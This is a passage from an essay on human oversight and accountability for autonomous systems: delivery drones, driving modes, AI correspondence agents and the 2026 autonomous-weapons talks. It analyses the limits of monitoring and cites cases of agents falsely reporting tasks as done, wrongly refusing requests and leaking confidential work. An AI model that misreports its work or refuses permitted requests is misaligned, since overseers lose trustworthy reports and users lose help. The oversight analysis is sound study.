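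The people with one action left made the best decisions and felt least responsible for the crash. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and understood it less well. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt or in their average accuracy. The groups held the AI's developer about equally responsible. According to the paper's summary, the same was true of the AI itself, although one of the paper's tests found some difference. So there is little sign that people who felt less responsible had shifted the responsibility to someone else.

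*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs et al., 2024) had already analysed the same experiment for accuracy and motivation. In the first situation, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but they had almost caught up by the ninth. People with one action found the work less meaningful than people with two or six, and the gap widened over only about ten minutes of working with the system.

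These results suggest a conflict between safety and responsibility, but they provide little evidence about the value of a human check. People given only one action did well because the AI had already chosen correctly for them. They could only approve that action or crash the drone by refusing, and they refused 22 times in about 700 decisions. In the first nine situations, the drone would have been safer if nobody had been there to refuse. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require oversight when accuracy improves only if the overseer has no meaningful choice.

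Participants' sense of responsibility was also a poor guide to their actual responsibility. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, whether they had one action or six, so by the control condition all the participants were equally blameless. Those with several useless actions still felt more responsible than those with only one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", such as two buttons that make no difference to the outcome. An employer could exploit this effect by giving a supervisor such buttons. She might then accept blame for accidents she could not have prevented, and so willingly become a moral crumple zone.

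The experiment has other limits. It measured felt responsibility with a single question, and its participants were lay people who lost nothing when a drone crashed. Every video ended in a crisis, whereas a real supervisor may go days without one. The AI's support was accurate until the staged crash at the end. If it had often been wrong, the people with one action would have lost their advantage, and they might have judged their own part differently after learning to distrust the AI.

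All four groups sat in the same place and acted at the same moment, so any conflict between safety and responsibility came from how much they could do. Designing a person's job therefore involves more than choosing where to put her.

### Four hard cases

In the earlier break-even example, the newer drone was more reliable than its supervisor, and adding her raised its errors from 10 to 54. If all errors do equal harm, the company has a safety reason to remove her. Keeping her so that somebody can answer for the errors would be odd, because the decision to keep her would cause most of them.

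As the drone improves, it also becomes harder to judge whether she is to blame for accepting one of its rare bad choices, because she can reasonably say that it is right far more often than she is. A human supervisor therefore adds less accountability, as well as less safety, when the machine is very reliable.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that human accountability remains relevant where an organisation has assigned it, even for tasks that AI performs more accurately. But the company does not have to assign it to the supervisor. The manager who chose the drone can explain why he thought it safe enough to fly over gardens, what the tests had shown and what would make him withdraw it. If a bad landing does far more harm than a late parcel, the company may still want a supervisor for safety, but it should not need her to answer for the manager's decision.

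*Time to veto, but no understanding.* A supervisor has a full minute to stop each landing, but her screen shows only the words "Approve site 4?" She can't tell which landings are bad, so she stops good and bad ones at the same rate. In the break-even formula, *d* equals *f*, so the threshold is 50%. The drone would have to choose badly more than half the time before her vetoes reduced the number of errors.

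If a bad landing does 100 times as much harm as a late parcel, her random vetoes reduce harm once more than about 1% of landings would be bad. But stopping every landing would then reduce harm further, so the company should ground the drone, which it can do without her.

She is also poorly placed to take the blame because, although she had the power to refuse, she could not have foreseen which refusal would matter. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* adds that ignorance does not always excuse an organisation, because it may have been obliged to obtain the knowledge it lacked. Here the company chose a screen that gave its supervisor no information, so it should answer for landings that a better screen would have allowed her to stop.

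A partial understanding may be enough for safety alone. An experienced supervisor might stop 60% of bad drone landings and hardly any good ones without being able to say what she notices. Tests could prove her value, and the company would be foolish to dismiss her because she couldn't explain her decisions. But if she let a drone land on a child, she could not tell the parents what she had looked for, and an inquiry would struggle to decide whether she had been careless or had met a case where her instinct failed.

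If a ship's missile defences must fire within two seconds, faster than a person can react, a sailor who has to approve each shot can only delay them. She would also take the blame for shots she had no chance to assess. The safety and accountability arguments therefore give the navy no reason to require her approval, and both support focusing on the captain who decides when to switch the system on. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly proposes that command can secure responsibility for how a force deploys fast weapons without constant direct control. Officers could exercise that command partly through directives they write before deployment.

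The arguments still differ over how to judge the captain's decision. Suppose tests suggest that the automatic mode will mistake one airliner in 100,000 for a missile. The captain switches it on beneath a busy air route, although she has no reason to expect an attack, and it shoots down an airliner. The navy's records may show that the automatic mode has saved more lives than any alternative. That would be a good safety reason to keep it, but it would not excuse the captain, who took a serious risk for almost no benefit. A court would need to know what she knew about the tests, the air traffic and the threat before she switched it on to decide whether she is to blame, while her crew would need a quick way to switch it off to prevent a second shootdown.

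Suppose an AI agent takes 5,000 small actions a day. Reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours, so a person reads 100 of them at random. If one of the 5,000 is a disaster, such as deleting a customer database, she has a 2% chance of seeing it, and the damage may already be done by the time she does. But if the agent wrongly refuses a request in one action out of ten, her sample will almost certainly include some of the refusals. Random checks can therefore put her in a good position to answer for the agent's general conduct, but they do very little to prevent a single catastrophic act.

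Some harmful patterns are too rare to show up reliably in a sample. Baum and colleagues imagine that the research group head's agent forwards an unpublished manuscript six times, each time for a sensible reason. Together, the messages spread confidential work much further than she would have allowed. If she read 2% of the agent's actions, she would miss all six messages about 89% of the time. She could do better by requiring the agent to ask her before it sends unpublished work to anyone.

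For safety, software could enforce such a rule by blocking the messages, with no person involved. Accountability requires somebody who chose the rule and can defend it to a colleague whose manuscript leaked. That person also needs a record that does not depend on the agent's own reports. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks that the state of the system showed they had not completed.

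The four cases suggest that where to place the human depends less than one might expect on whether the purpose is safety or accountability. The machine's speed, its reliability and the information available rule out many places for either purpose. In each case, both safety and accountability depend at least partly on somebody who chose, configured or activated the machine. Safety requires that person's choices to turn out well often enough, while accountability requires the person to have had good reasons for them.

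### How each argument supports the other

People who expect to answer for an accident have a reason to prevent it. Champagne (2025) stresses in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that this pressure has to come before a company releases an autonomous robot, because afterwards the developers can say that nothing they did caused the robot's particular decision. A drone manager who knows he will have to explain his landing rules to injured people is more likely to test those rules first.

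This works only if the consequences reach someone who can improve the machine. *Find the Gap* argues that even the people who help build and run autonomous systems rarely have roles that make them answerable to the people those systems may harm. After the death of Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. Punishing the driver may have encouraged other safety drivers to watch the road, but it gave managers little reason to change the software.

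People also respond to responsibility in different ways. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that marked students' tests. One felt that students were owed a human assessment, and said somebody should be responsible for the grade because "we can't say it is the AI". Another felt safer making decisions because the responsibility was shared. The first attitude probably makes a supervisor check the AI's marking more carefully, but the second could lead to less checking.

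A supervisor's fear of blame can even make a machine more dangerous than it would be unsupervised. Suppose the drones carry urgent medicines, so that refusing a good landing does as much harm as allowing a bad one. In the earlier example, the supervisor reduced the older drone's errors from 200 to 129 in 10,000 deliveries. After the company dismisses a colleague over an accident, she becomes more cautious. She now catches 70% of bad choices instead of 60%, but refuses 3% of good ones instead of 0.5%. The total rises to 354 errors, compared with 200 if the drone flew unsupervised. Accountability would have improved safety only if she also had to answer for undelivered medicines.

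Safety measures can, in turn, make blame fairer. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes that people's responsibility for AI systems should match their ability and authority, the same standard Abbink proposes for drivers. If the company gives its supervisor a second camera angle and a button that makes the drone hover, she can prevent more accidents, and it is fairer to hold her responsible when she fails to. Safety measures that give a person more information, time or authority can therefore serve both safety and accountability.

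Greying out dangerous actions, by contrast, can improve safety by taking authority away from the supervisor. By the same principle, responsibility should then move with the authority. If the company's software leaves the supervisor only one action, the company should answer for that action as if it had flown the drone itself. In the experiment, people with only one action felt less responsible but did not hold the developer more responsible, so a company cannot assume that everyone will understand that it is responsible unless it says so in advance.

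### Whether accountability matters in itself

If accountability mattered only because it prevents harm, it could not justify keeping a person in control whose presence did not make anyone safer. Königs (2022) comes close to this view in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, arguing that responsibility gaps would not weaken deterrence, because careless or malicious people would still be to blame.

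Sparrow also claims that an army disrespects its enemies if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. Königs replies that a message of respect matters very little compared with saving even one life. He adds that a government could show respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. Finally, he argues that such killings express disrespect only by convention, and that people would have good reason to change the convention if autonomous weapons behaved better than soldiers.

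Königs is persuasive about the choice between a message and a life, but his point about convention is weaker. Many insults depend on convention too, but a person who knows a gesture is insulting still wrongs somebody by making it, and an army could not excuse itself by saying that people might one day stop minding.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also think safety is the more important issue. They deny that responsibility gaps exist because, they argue, a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others. The question for them is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, therefore want the debate to focus on *control gaps*, which are mismatches between the control a machine exercises and the moral control it ought to have or imitate.

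Closing a control gap would still leave a question of accountability, because somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the people who bear that risk may ask why. If drones injure one person per million deliveries, some of the injured will be neighbours who never ordered anything. The company cannot justify the risk to them just by saying it meets the company's own standard.

Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. But Königs had already considered such a definition in a footnote, where he wrote that if a gap had to be problematic to count as one, his conclusion would be that there are no responsibility gaps. Defining the term differently therefore cannot show that harms without a culprit matter. Champagne's argument also concerns robots that make particular decisions without any say from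 their makers, and he accepts that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions.

Accountability can seem to require an answer even when answering cannot prevent any harm. Suppose the drone company has closed and destroyed its drones and software. A girl injured by one of the drones has been fully compensated, and her parents ask the former manager why he allowed flights over their street. His answer would not make anyone safer, but refusing to give one would seem wrong. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how people harmed by AI can make sense of what happened to them, and finds an important role for feelings such as resentment. The manager's answer could help the parents decide whether they have reason to resent him.

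People may have this intuition only because explanations usually help to prevent accidents, but that would not show that the parents are mistaken to want an answer. The case gives some reason to think that accountability matters in itself, but it does not show that accountability matters enough to justify additional injuries. If keeping a supervisor led to one more injured child a year, the company could hardly justify this to the child's parents by saying that it kept the supervisor so that somebody could answer to them.

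The former manager can give his explanation whether or not a supervisor watched the flight. If accountability has value beyond safety, that value is a stronger reason to require records and explanations of decisions than to put a person at the controls.

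## Designs meant to secure both safety and accountability

People can direct a machine and answer for what it does without sitting at its controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control that a system can meet even if nobody approves each of its acts. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. They count the machine's operators and surroundings as part of the system. So if an autonomous car is bad at avoiding cyclists, a city could help bring it under meaningful control by giving it a separate lane.

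### Where the two conditions come from

Both conditions adapt a theory of ordinary responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On their view, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger on the street may know she ought to help but be unable to leave the house, so she is not to blame. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the process is not her own. But someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she chose to rely on the coin.

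Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. Whether it tracks a reason depends on what it would do if the facts were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A delivery drone tracks the presence of children if it would not land with a child in the garden but would land if the garden were empty. A good record does not prove that a machine tracks the right reason. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

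Tracking mainly serves the safety argument, because a drone that holds back whenever a child is present does less harm, no matter who is watching. The accountability argument depends more on tracing, which provides a person who knows enough to answer for the drone. Expecting to answer for it may also make that person more careful.

Tracing can fail even when nobody means to misuse a machine. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that only commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Others might blame whoever neglected the training. Either way, the drone company can avoid the problem by requiring the manager who will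 answer for accidents to study the engineers' list of known failures before approving a route.

Writing such a duty into a procedure may not be enough. The Dutch government and some scholars think commanders have enough control if they plan an attack properly, by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close in time or place, but they doubt that commanders could meet the tracing condition today. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, according to whom a general deploying such a weapon would first have to judge whether it could obey the law on that particular battlefield, whether her staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could take it over.

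A system can also meet both conditions and still do terrible harm. Suppose a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are wrong, and that the attack traces back to her. She is guilty and can be held accountable, but the people she attacks are no safer.

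### The dual-mode car

In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio applied tracking to a *dual-mode* car, which can drive itself or let a person drive. They observed that people often have several reasons for a single action. A driver may want the car to steer right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and, ultimately, do her job well. They call the immediate reasons *proximal* and the longer-range ones *distal*. Distal reasons can also belong to other people, such as the public, whose safety traffic law protects.

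Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their example of a driver called Lucy. On the way home she wants to drive, and the car hands over control. A few minutes later its sensors detect an obstruction and Lucy is not slowing down, so the car takes control back to prevent a collision. It follows a simple rule:

1. Act on an immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a longer-range one.
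2. Among the reasons that pass this test, act on the most immediate.

Lucy would have had more direct control in an ordinary car, but it would have followed her steering into the obstruction and defeated her plan to get home safely. If meaningful control means that the car responds to the reasons that matter, a well-designed automated mode can provide more of it than manual driving. Here the car checks the driver, which reverses the roles in the earlier break-even calculation, so the car's false alarms now count against it.

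The example leaves open who would be responsible for a mistake. If the car wrongly took over and hit a cyclist, Lucy would not be to blame, because the car had overruled her. As with the greyed-out actions in the drone experiment, the design preserves accountability only if responsibility moves with authority. Somebody at the manufacturer would have to understand when the car takes over and accept responsibility for that choice.

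Engineers could not apply the rule literally. Suppose Lucy wants to stop for an injured cyclist, but stopping would make her late for a meeting and conflict with her longer-range plan to do well at work. Step 1 would then forbid the car from stopping. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio did not claim to have settled which reasons a car should follow, and they expected reasonable people to disagree.

### Whose reasons count

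*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes *motivating* reasons, the beliefs and desires that move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind that concept depend on them. A drug addict, for example, acts on a craving and a belief that the drug will satisfy it, which are motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons to stop.

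On this reading, the unlawful commander's weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, because it responds to her wish for an advantage, not to the reasons against the attack. Tracking then does more for safety but may do less for accountability. Many moral theories hold that a reason to prevent suffering is a reason for everyone. Knowing that a weapon responds to such a reason would therefore not help identify one person as its controller.

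Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons a machine responds to come from somebody's role. Everybody may have a reason to respect confidentiality, but the head of a research group has a particular duty to protect her group's unpublished work. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only where somebody has such a role. A defender of the two conditions could also rely on tracing to identify the responsible person.

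A machine that followed only good reasons might also have too much power over its owner. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but few people would want a car that could refuse to make it. A manufacturer could prevent such refusals by designing the car to respond to reasons about how to drive but not about where its owner ought to go.

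### When the reasons do not settle the matter

People who agree on which reasons count may still find that these reasons favour no single option. Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. More information or a faster computer may not settle such a choice either.

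This affects accountability more than safety. If a hospital's AI system could reasonably have recommended either of two patients for a transplant, neither choice is a safety failure. But the doctor may have to explain the choice to the family of the patient who was not chosen. If the system cites the other patient's age, it gives a reason for choosing that patient but does not explain why age outweighed the reasons for choosing the family's relative.

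Some theorists want systems to make no recommendation in such cases, though Kozlovski warns that this could make them much less useful. He also discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that a person can create a reason to choose an option by committing to it. A hospital could have its system rule out the bad options and leave that commitment to the doctor. Trivial choices do not need a person to make them as they arise. If the drone finds two acceptable landing spots, the company can let it pick one at random. The company is then accountable for choosing that method, just as a person is who decides by tossing a coin.

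The same difficulty limits how far anyone can measure tracking. Kozlovski imagines an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over grievances such as unpaid wages. A computer could assign numbers to deterrence and reconciliation and calculate the best response, but the precision would be false because there is no common unit for comparing the two.

Engineers can still measure whether a machine responds to one specific reason. The drone company could set up 300 test gardens twice, once with a child-sized dummy and once without, and check that the drone lands only when the dummy is absent. If the drone gets all 300 pairs right, the company can claim with 95% confidence that it would fail in at most about 1% of similar pairs. To avoid the wolf classifier's mistake, the company would also have to vary the weather, the lawn and the dummy's clothes. Santoni de Sio and van den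 Hoven accept that somebody must decide how reliable the response has to be. These tests help with safety, but they cannot produce a single score for how well the drone responds to everything that matters.

### Four properties that engineers can build

*Meaningful human control*, by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, translates tracking and tracing into four properties of a system. Its examples are a partly automated car and software that scores job interviews. The table applies these properties to the delivery drone.

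| Property | What an engineer could do | Argument it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits, and the machine stays within them. | Ask customers and neighbours where flights are acceptable, and fence the drone out of other places. | Safety |
| People and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. | Show the supervisor what the drone will do next and who has control, and test whether she understands the display. | Safety |
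| People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. | Measure how long a supervisor needs to judge a landing, and make the drone hover at least that long. | Both |
| Records link the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible. | Record who chose each landing rule and why, and tell them beforehand that they will answer for it. | Accountability |

The moral limits concern what people ought to do with a machine as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure a person, but that is not an acceptable use. Engineers already know how to enforce many technical limits. Some aircraft, for example, block commands that would take them outside their safe range. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily express them in numbers. The paper therefore proposes that people, not machines, decide when a system should go beyond them.

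If a person and an autonomous system represent a situation in incompatible ways, a driver may believe that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. In hiring, software may score "teamwork" using a different definition from the employer's, so the employer may misread the score.

The third property makes the earlier match between responsibility, ability and authority more exact. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. For example, a manager may have the final say over hiring but only sign off on the software's recommendations. An engineer could give him the time and information to assess the candidates himself. Otherwise, his employer should reduce his responsibility.

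The links in the fourth property run in both directions. Whoever sets the pass mark for the interviews should know at the time that she is responsible for its effects, and an investigator should later be able to trace a candidate's rejection back to her decision. The problem of many hands makes this difficult, especially when several machines are also involved.

The four properties secure both safety and accountability only in combination. For example, an aircraft that blocks a pilot's dangerous commands also needs records that show who designed the block and must answer for it. *Meaningful human control* holds that a system completely lacking any one of the properties is not under meaningful control, and that even a system with all four might not be. It does not specify how much of each is enough. Because it supports the properties with argument and examples rather than a trial, engineers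 can use them to find weaknesses in a design but not to prove that it is safe.

### Rules set before an agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight* for AI agents that take too many steps for anyone to approve each one. A person controls such an agent mainly by setting rules before it acts and revising them afterwards. The proposal builds on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues shift most of the effort to planning, teaching and learning because people monitor machines poorly over long periods.

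Before the agent starts to handle her correspondence, the research group head in their example writes a *normative agenda* that covers

- what the agent is for, such as arranging meetings and drafting routine replies, and which purpose comes first in a conflict;
- what it may and may not do, such as which files it may send and to whom;
- what it should consider when no rule settles the case, such as her duty to her students;
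- when it must refer a matter to her, for example because it is uncertain, the stakes are high or its recent decisions show a worrying pattern.

She does not have to think of every rule herself. Her roles as a supervisor and an employee already supply many of them, and she can test a draft on simulated messages. The rules can also have exceptions. For instance, the agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists unless they are long-standing collaborators.

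Afterwards she looks through the agent's records for patterns not visible in any single message, such as repeated refusals of students' requests. She may then realise that she wanted students to come first, and add this to the agenda.

### How the correspondence agent can fail

Baum and colleagues name four kinds of failure, which help to establish who should answer for the harm.

- In a *specification failure*, the agenda leaves out something that the group head's role required, such as the priority of students. She has to answer for this.
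- In a *translation failure*, the software cannot represent her agenda properly. It may turn a rule with exceptions into a flat ban, or take so long to adopt a revision that her next inspection covers behaviour under the old rules. The company that supplied the agent has to answer.
- In a *compliance failure*, the agent has the right rule but does not follow it. The supplier has to answer for this too.
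- In an *inspection failure*, nobody properly checks what the agent did. The group head has to answer if she skipped the records, and the supplier if they were unreadable.

Even if none of these failures occurs, she may still have to explain a harm to its victim under strict moral answerability. The approach therefore makes it likely that somebody will have to answer for a harm.

Its effect on safety depends heavily on when the agent refers a matter to her. In a hypothetical case, the agent handles 320 messages a day and refers 16 of them. If it refers 80% of the harmful messages and she stops 60% of those, together they stop 48% of the harmful messages. That may well be better than having her approve all 320, because people are poor at checking long runs of requests. But if the agent refers only 20% of the harmful messages, they stop only 12%, and she could not raise that above 20% even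 with perfect judgement.

The agent, like a driverless taxi that calls a remote worker, can ask for help only with problems it notices. Baum and colleagues therefore also want safeguards outside the agent, such as software that limits the agent's network access or calls a person when it detects a warning sign. These safeguards can prevent harm that a later inspection would find only after it had happened.

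### Luck and the illusion of control

Suppose two group heads write equally careful agendas, and neither makes an exception for collaborators who write as journalists. Only one receives a message from such a collaborator, and her agent offends a valuable colleague. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when people judge someone partly by events she did not control. Baum and colleagues say that anticipatory oversight changes the source of this luck but does not remove it. The group head now depends less on whether the agent happens to act well and more on whether her agenda happens to cover the cases that arise.

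They argue that the unlucky group head is not to blame if she could not reasonably have foreseen the gap. After an accident, however, the gap can look more obvious than it was. An inquiry could judge her more fairly if it had a dated copy of the agenda and a record of what she knew when she wrote it.

Such records can also create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection reports may satisfy a regulator without changing what an agent does. They think their requirements make this easier to detect but cannot prevent it.

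Their idea of tracking can be tested by changing the agenda, which should change the agent's behaviour. The group head could tell the agent to refer every student's request to her for a week, then compare the requests she received with the messages in her inbox. Her employer could also check how often inspections lead to revisions. If fifty inspections have led to none, either the first agenda was unusually good or the inspections were not careful.

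Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably do not meet their requirements. Where the risk is high and oversight depends on those requirements, they think people should wait to use agents until the agents meet them. Their account leaves out cases in which several agents negotiate with one another or the principal is an institution, so it does not settle who should answer for a case like the Hugging Face breach, in which a company's agents acted together.

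For now, anticipatory oversight best suits work in which people can repair mistakes, such as a wrongly declined meeting, after an inspection. Where a single act could be disastrous, people also need a barrier or a timely referral. If those safeguards failed, the agenda and the records would still help show who had to explain why.

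## Which reason laws, armed forces and AI companies rely on

Rules that require human control often come with several stated reasons, or none. One way to tell which reason a rule depends on is to ask whether it would still be justified if the machine became demonstrably safer than the people who now do or supervise its work. A rule that exists only for safety would lose its justification, but one meant to ensure that somebody can answer for the machine would still be justified.

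It is hard to demonstrate that an autonomous system is safer, because a clean record proves little about rare failures. Even if this were shown, some rules would remain for reasons other than safety or accountability, such as respect for the people a weapon kills.

### What governments agreed about weapons in September 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the treaty's expert group agreed on the elements of a possible future instrument without saying whether it should be binding.

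The group defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Shortly before the group adopted the final version, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the designers' purpose makes no difference. According to a United Nations transcript, a weapon counts if it can pick its own targets within a class, such as enemy radars. A Patriot battery would therefore presumably count even with its automatic mode switched off.

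The key words on human involvement are "control and human judgment". In den Bosch told a later meeting that the group requires these to ensure that armed forces comply with the law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Because the law exists largely to protect people, this reason for control is close to the safety argument. It would weaken if a weapon obeyed the law better than soldiers do.

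The reason would still apply, however, because the law places its duties on states and individuals, not on machines. In den Bosch said in an interview carried by ThePrint that other governments make this argument. Somebody would still have to judge that an attack was lawful before launching the weapon, but that could be a commander at headquarters, and nobody would necessarily have to watch the weapon fly.

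Governments were able to agree on the phrase "control and human judgment" partly because they understand it differently. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Austria said humans must always remain in control. Italy said people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly, which is compatible with both views.

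### How much a commander has to understand

How well people must understand these weapons was as contentious as how much control they must have over them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that a draft no longer required the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Predictability and reliability make weapons easier to use safely, while traceability and explainability help establish afterwards who should answer for an attack.

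The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reports that a July draft again contained all four requirements. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war.) But some governments objected that such terms had no agreed legal meaning. On 3 September In den Bosch presented a revised draft that spelled out what the disputed terms meant. He had also changed a duty to ensure understanding into a duty to ensure that a matter *can* be understood. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation that understanding itself is hard to guarantee. His summary of the final text likewise mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

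This small change affects whether a commander can be blamed. If she has to understand her weapon, she will meet the knowledge condition by doing her duty. If the weapon only has to be understandable, she may launch it without understanding it. An inquiry could still ask why she did not find out, but it would have to show that she should have.

Campaigners rely openly on the accountability argument. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a line in the draft saying that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The coalition added that both are possible only with meaningful human control. Almost any government can accept the draft's line, because it leaves open which person is responsible. An army could send a weapon to search a city alone for a week and say that the commander was responsible throughout. The coalition's addition would rule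 out that claim, but it is also the premise that Himmelreich and others reject in the accountability argument.

The governments agreed in the final text that people remain accountable, but left much of how that would work to be settled later. Many of them were disappointed with the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on how people should exercise judgment and control, and France listed putting accountability into practice among the subjects that needed more work.

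### Why the November conference did not start treaty negotiations

Before the treaty's review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines "without human control or accountability", as the Los Angeles Times put it in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to Anews.

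On 21 November the conference agreed only that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president says some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Anews reported that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, possibly a binding protocol, in 2028.

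The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and say existing law is enough. At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to have large advantages that would reduce harm. It called human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. The American government argued in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), an earlier statement to the talks, that the technology could bring humanitarian benefits and help armed forces comply with the law.

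Like supporters of the safety argument, both governments therefore judge the weapons by how much harm they do, but they expect a different result. Their position resembles Arkin's, and proof that autonomous weapons were safer than soldiers would strengthen it. Campaigners suspect that the military powers mainly want to develop the weapons without restrictions.

The claim that existing law is enough also does not rebut the accountability argument. War crimes require intent or knowledge, so if a weapon did something unexpected, a court might have nobody to convict under existing law, even if the weapon was usually reliable.

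### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC also wants people to keep control over the use of force and never hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

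Its objection to unpredictability concerns more than how often weapons fail. Suppose one weapon hits a wrong target in 1 attack out of 100, and nobody can tell when. A second hits a wrong target in 2 attacks out of 100, but only in fog. The first errs less often, but a commander with the second can avoid its errors by waiting for clear weather. If she launches it in fog anyway, it is also easy to say what she did wrong. The ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore still have a purpose even if an unpredictable machine made fewer errors than soldiers on average. It would lose that purpose only if people could also foresee and limit the machine's failures.

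The ICRC gives several reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. This reason would weaken if a machine could recognise surrender better than a frightened soldier can. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt the weapons, and that armed groups or criminals would acquire or modify them. A more capable machine would not remove that danger, because a weapon that is very good at finding people could be worse in the hands of a criminal. The objection to letting machines make life-and-death decisions would also remain, and it concerns dignity as much as accountability.

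The limit to objects that are military by nature addresses the risk that a target's status will change after a weapon is launched. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to ordinary service by the afternoon, so a weapon launched at noon with the bus on its target list might hit civilians. Warships rarely change their status in this way. Better sensors might one day let a weapon detect that the soldiers have gone, so this limit depends more on the present abilities of machines than the ban on targeting people does.

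### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government explained that no single level suits every situation and that judgment does not require manual control, because an officer can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon.

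The directive relies on the safety argument, since its stated purpose is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from these reviews if an operator supervises them.

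Accountability plays a smaller role in the directive. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI hold its personnel responsible for the AI they use. If a weapon were safer than soldiers, these duties would still make sense. But the requirement for human judgment could shrink without any change to the directive's wording, because less judgment might count as "appropriate". Testing would still be necessary to show that the weapon was safer.

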